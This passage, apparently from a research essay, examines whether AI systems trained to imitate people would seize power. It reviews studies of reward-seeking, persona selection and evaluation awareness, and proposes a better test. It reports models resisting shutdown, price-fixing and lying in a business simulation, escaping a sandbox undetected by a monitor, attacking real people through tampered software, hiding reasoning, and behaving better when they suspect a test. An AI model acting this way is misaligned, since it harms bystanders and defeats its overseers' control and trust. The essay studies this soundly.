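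Reward training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on rewards that a program can check, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it is a reason not to treat one run of o3 as typical.

Researchers have begun to study why some training runs produce reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare.

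Suppose, for example, that each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy that works in that round, and there are 20 rounds. A trick that suits only one kind of task starts with a weight of one in 1,000, and reward-seeking starts with one in a million. If all 20 rounds use that task, both strategies double 20 times and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the rounds cover ten kinds of task equally, the trick doubles only twice, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common. Developers can't simply avoid variety, because it usually helps a model learn general skills.

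### Whether human restraint survives

Some evidence suggests that reward training leaves the imitator mostly unchanged. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the internal features of several models during reward training. The changes were small and gradual, mostly in features near the output that affect formatting. Directly adjusting these features recovered about 80% of the improvement from training, which suggests that reward training mainly draws out abilities the base model already had.

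Rewards also can't reinforce an action that the system never tries. If the imitator would seize control one time in a billion, and training includes ten million opportunities, there is only about a 1% chance that it ever seizes control and is rewarded for it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies how the results of training depend on the starting probability by raising or lowering a base model's probability of producing an exact piece of text before rewarding the model for producing it.

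Both points are reassuring only up to a limit. A small internal change can make a large difference to behaviour, and training that only draws out something the workers sometimes did can still produce an office system that always pays. Training may also produce a rare action if the steps towards it earn rewards. Four steps that each have one chance in 100 would all happen by luck only once in 100 million attempts, but training can make the first step common before the system tries the second.

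Some troubling traits come from imitation rather than rewards. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model is trained further by imitating example answers. It traced a tendency towards blackmail in a highly contrived scenario largely to the AI that had written those answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different AI write the answers removed the blackmail, while deleting the prompts did not. If an AI trained on rewards writes the examples, a later model can pick up the effects of those rewards by imitating that AI instead of a human.

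Byrnes expects AI to lose its human restraint if it becomes far more capable than people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can in practice achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about whatever it wants. Imitators are not ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but a search is, because it uses any means its objective doesn't rule out. If the objective is to make someone happy, drugging them by force might score well. If the objective penalises lying only when someone notices, the system learns not to get caught.

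Byrnes thinks today's language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation and so will never become superintelligent without a major change. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years and hoping to find new sciences and industries inside. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only a process that selects ideas for their results could do this reliably for so long, and that this process would gradually reduce the influence of human text to almost nothing.

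One commenter replied that people also choose actions for their results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A system built on imitation might keep those instincts as it learned. The commenter imagined competent adults who could remember only the last hour but could write. With enough careful notes, they might still invent new things, and they would do so with human motives. Even so, the commenter thought developers who added reward training to language models would probably make the models ruthless by accident, unless the developers were very careful or lucky.

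Byrnes is persuasive about a system that has learned almost everything by searching for results. Today's models learn from both imitation and rewards, and his argument doesn't establish how much reward training such a model can undergo before it loses its restraint. The same commenter pointed out that rewards make up a growing share of training, which should make Byrnes less sure that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation. If rewards already supply more of those abilities than he thinks, then by his own reasoning today's models are closer to being ruthless than he assumes. The later versions of o3 are consistent with that worry but Olmo 3 is not, so the answer probably depends on the particular training run.

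## Testing real language models

Reward training seems to have affected o3 and Olmo 3 differently, so assessors have to test each model separately. Nobody can safely give a model real control of the world to see what it does, so tests can only measure how closely it imitates people in ordinary situations and how it behaves when testers offer it a little real power, or much more power in a made-up scenario.

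### How closely models imitate people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to imitate human choices. They rewrote the data from 160 psychology experiments as ordinary text and trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on it (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), the resulting model predicted people's behaviour better than the original Llama and existing psychological models, even on some tasks that were missing from its training data.

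This supports Cohen and Hutter's fourth step, that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, but only for situations that differ modestly from the training data. The new tasks were still psychology experiments, which can't give participants a real chance to seize total control.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no account of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The paper argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including patterns that no human could produce. If so, Centaur resembles people because its data came from people, and nothing in its design would keep its behaviour humanlike in situations the data don't cover. However, Centaur did well on new tasks, which it would not have done if it had only memorised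 the experiments in its training data, so it must have learned something more general about people.

Other researchers try to imitate one person at a time. A digital twin is a model that is given information about a person, such as their survey answers, and must answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises the published results. In one study, twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. Adding survey answers raised this to 0.86, compared with 0.74 for twins given only basic facts such as age and sex. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality test but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money.

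These scores account for people not always repeating their own answers. Another set of twins, based on 2,058 Americans, had a raw accuracy of about 0.72 and an adjusted score of 0.88. The ratio of the two implies that people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes how the participants repeated 17 experimental tasks in a later round to measure this consistency.

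The results look weaker when the questions differ more from the information about the person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748 on new outcomes, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random guessing. The detailed twins closed about 32% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, and models given no information about the person did only modestly worse. Detailed data did make the twins better at ranking people relative to one another, though the correlation remained modest.

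Most of these errors are probably one ordinary answer given in place of another, so they don't suggest that a twin would do something no person would. But they are a problem for anyone who wants the office system to act as one carefully chosen worker, because it might instead behave like a typical person with that worker's job and age.

The twins' answers also varied less than real people's answers. Suppose that one worker in 10,000 would seize total control. That worker's twin might answer much like the others, so an assessor who tested all 10,000 twins might find none that would seize control. If the deployed system also tended towards average answers, it would be safer than the people it imitated. Otherwise, testing the twins would give false reassurance.

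### What models do when they have a chance to gain power

Early tests mostly used questions or games. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often gave answers in favour of acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. A year later, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark tested AI agents in text adventure games and measured how much power they gained and how much harm they did. Those models are now obsolete, but later tests use many of the same ideas.

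The test by Tice and colleagues is especially useful because it covers base models as well as those with further training. It contains 4,174 scenarios about topics such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option would always help a system pursue almost any goal, for example by bringing it more resources or preventing a shutdown. An AI model wrote the scenarios from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. The researchers presented each scenario in eight formats, varying the wording and the order of the options, because both can easily change small models' answers.

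These base models came close to pure imitation, but their mid-training included practice with multiple-choice questions. A more serious limitation for judging human imitation is that the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, so its answer was a prediction about an AI character. A version with a human employee as the decision-maker would better test what an imitator of people would do. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a plan, so a model might pick the bad option but never act on it.

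Further training can give a model preferences that its base model doesn't have. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says a coin flip will decide whether the next task is a harmless probability problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to complete the user's sentence with the result of the flip. It gave the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, the trained model strongly favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

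That preference is reassuring, but other tests of further-trained models are less so. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which the developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. The model agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which some leading models resisted shutdown while they had unfinished tasks.

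The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A second AI watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of runs. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same there, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The escapes measure capability, since the researchers asked for them. The refusals are better evidence of disposition, though a model that refuses an instruction to escape might still take an opportunity that nobody mentioned.

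| Test | Base model | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad option in the scenarios, ordinary web text (Tice and colleagues) | 45% | 34% |
| Same scenarios, with added text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 9% |
| Same scenarios, with added text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | Between the two figures above |
| Result of a coin flip (Marks and colleagues) | About 50% for the preferred task | Strongly favours the preferred task |
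| Running a simulated business (Marks and colleagues) | No result | Fixed prices and lied |
| Told to escape a sandbox (凤凰网科技) | No result | Refused in 64% of runs |

In the first three rows, the researchers also told the further-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The base-model column is more relevant to imitation, and it contains no case of a model taking power by its own actions. The 45% is slightly below chance. The more dramatic behaviour comes from models that have had further training, which can reinforce actions that no demonstrator would take. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation of that incident is evidence about reward-trained agents, not pure imitators.

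### How stories about AI affect the results

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding text about well-behaved AIs reduced bad choices far more than removing most discussion of AI did. This is convenient for developers, because the removal relied on a keyword filter that discarded more than 9% of the training documents.

For each test scenario the added documents covered, the researchers produced about 2,800 documents describing an AI in a similar position that made the right choice and explained why. Bad choices fell about as sharply on 1,503 scenarios without matching documents, so the model had learned something broader about how AIs behave, rather than only remembering the approved answers.

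Training on text about badly behaved AIs made the model choose badly only slightly more often in the matching scenarios, and no more often in the others. After the same further training, the model trained on this text made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. So training on fiction about hostile AIs doesn't reliably make a model hostile, at least at this size, although the team found other ways of adding such text that did lasting damage.

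Further training slightly increased bad choices in the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in that further training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the added documents dealt with deception and power-seeking. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base training gave most of their benefit, so developers could try this on a model they had already largely built.

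The office system could be affected too if it began as a language model. It learned from recordings of human workers, but colleagues might call it "the AI" in their emails. It might then draw on what it had read about AIs instead of what it had learned from the workers. An assessor should therefore test it both when it is described as a human worker and when it is described as an AI.

### Characters behind the assistant

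Marks and colleagues think something similar happens in every chatbot. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns from its training text to simulate a wide range of characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, the assistant has the disposition of a human-like character, and we can predict its behaviour by asking what sort of person would do what it has been trained to do.

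Their best evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, it also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. The code mentioned neither, but someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to play a malicious character.

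Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time, and an honest one does so by mistake one time in 100. One example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both kinds of programmer would have provided it, so the examples would not be evidence of malice and the probability would stay at 1%. This matches an experiment in which researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code and the model no longer became broadly malicious.

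Studies of models' internal workings support the same account. One study found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and changing its strength made the model behave better or worse. Another study found an internal direction that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

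The coin-flip result fits Marks and colleagues' account less neatly. The model was writing the user's words, yet the assistant's preferences influenced the outcome. A simulated person can't decide how a coin lands, so something outside the assistant character may have been acting in its favour. Marks and colleagues expect that much more further training would create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character, though they saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025.

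If persona selection is right, dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes. Marks and colleagues name ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. An assessor could search for these inside the model, using the many examples of ambitious and resentful people in its training text. But this search would miss a well-meaning character who took power to do good.

### Human drives with greater abilities

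Bengio and colleagues think imitation itself could be dangerous. People want to stay alive, and their writing shows it, so a model trained to reproduce that writing may acquire a similar drive without anyone intending it. Surviving and gaining power also help with almost any other goal. Training on people's approval then rewards a model for how its answers affect the people judging them, which can teach it to influence people. They conclude that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

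Michael Cohen is an author of both this paper and the defence of imitation learning. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be very unlikely to cause extinction and still be dangerous.

Such drives alone don't settle whether an AI would seize control, though. Almost every office worker wants to stay alive, but very few would kill a colleague to do so. A good imitator would copy people's guilt, affection and contentment along with their wish to survive. The danger depends on which of these is strongest when a person becomes able to take control, and the evidence on human behaviour leaves that very uncertain.

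Tests of current models don't yet show where the drives come from. Much of the deception and self-preservation that Bengio and colleagues cite appeared in models that had further training, so it could have come from imitation, rewards or both. Running the same test on a base model and on later versions of it would help separate the causes. If resistance to shutdown were already common when the base model wrote as a person, imitation would be the more likely source.

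### Models that suspect a test

Any of these tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether it behaved differently as a result.

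*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's results for the same model, which come closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how strongly those states were connected to the model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real decision, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic reported little or nothing about whether the decisions became better or worse, or by how much.

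The worst case would be a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly otherwise. Suppose it gets 1,000 opportunities to seize control and takes none. We would normally conclude, by the rule of three, that it seizes control less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those cases, only the other 40 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The limit would then rise to about 7%, assuming we knew which 40 they were.

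Two small experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Telling them the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the other experiment, in which researchers weakened features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

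However, models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse.

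This may explain peralice's result, since the added sentence announced a test and also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model may hack if it thinks the testers want to see how well it can hack, but may hold back if it thinks they are checking its honesty. Hsu and Arnesen's result therefore suggests that assessors need to know both whether the model noticed the test and what it thought the test was for.

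A model may also mistake real events for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid justifications for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said the setting was simulated.

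I find this advice convincing. It implies that restraint is weak evidence if the model thought examiners were watching for misconduct, but that a grab for power is still worrying even if the model called the situation a simulation, because it might say the same about a real opportunity. An unprecedented chance to take over the world would look more like a test than almost anything else in the model's experience.

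Reading the model's written reasoning may become less helpful. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about six minutes. A model that can do this might also suspect a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

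Pure base models have not been trained to please an examiner, but their output still depends on what kind of text the prompt appears to come from. If a scenario reads like the opening of a thriller, a base model may write what a character in a thriller would do. An artificial scenario could therefore make the model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary office work.

### A more informative test

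A better test would check whether an imitator can predict how people behave with more power than anyone in its training data had. Researchers could run a new version of the Swiss experiments, in which leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. They would train an imitator only on leaders with the least power, then have it make decisions as a leader with the most. In the original study, the rate of selfish choices rose from 39% among the least powerful leaders to 78% among the most powerful. In 100 decisions, an imitator that still chose as the least powerful leaders did would make about 39 selfish choices, and an accurate one about 78, so even a small experiment could tell them apart. The new results would have to stay unpublished until the test was over, because they might otherwise end up in the model's training data.

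Such a test would distinguish accuracy from safety. The imitator that made 78 selfish choices would have copied people correctly in a situation it had never seen, as Cohen and Hutter's argument requires, but it would also have copied the behaviour that makes us worry about people with power. The imitator that made 39 selfish choices would be less selfish than its demonstrators, but its operators could no longer use human behaviour to predict what it would do.

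The researchers could then repeat the experiment with larger gaps between the training data and the test. If the imitator's errors grew as the gap widened, nobody should trust it to behave like a person when it could take over the world. If the errors stayed small through several large increases in the gap, trusting it would be more reasonable, although total control would still be much further from the training data than anything tested. Running every test on the base model and on each later version would show whether a change came from imitation or from further training. The prompts should describe the decision-maker as a human in some runs and an AI in others.

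The opportunities should appear in ordinary work, so that the system is less likely to suspect a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses real, anonymised conversations with a recent model to simulate how a new one would behave in use. For the office system, an assessor could replay a real working day and add one harmless change, such as a password that seems to open another department's accounts. Some workers should face the same change so that the assessor can compare their behaviour with the system's. The assessor should also vary what the system believes about the purpose of the exercise, as Hsu and Arnesen did, because restraint across all of these versions is much stronger evidence than restraint in one.

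Even this can't remove the problem completely. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking whether a test seems real to a model requires data from actual use. A test of total control also has to be harmless, unlike a real opportunity, and a capable model could look for that difference. The assessor should therefore keep watching for the system taking small amounts of access it doesn't need once it is in use, when the stakes are real but still low enough for people to correct it.

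To show with 95% confidence that the system takes such an opportunity less than once in 10,000 times, an assessor would need to give it about 30,000 opportunities and see it take none of them. The opportunities would have to differ from one another, because repeating one scenario 30,000 times would mostly show how the system behaves in that scenario.
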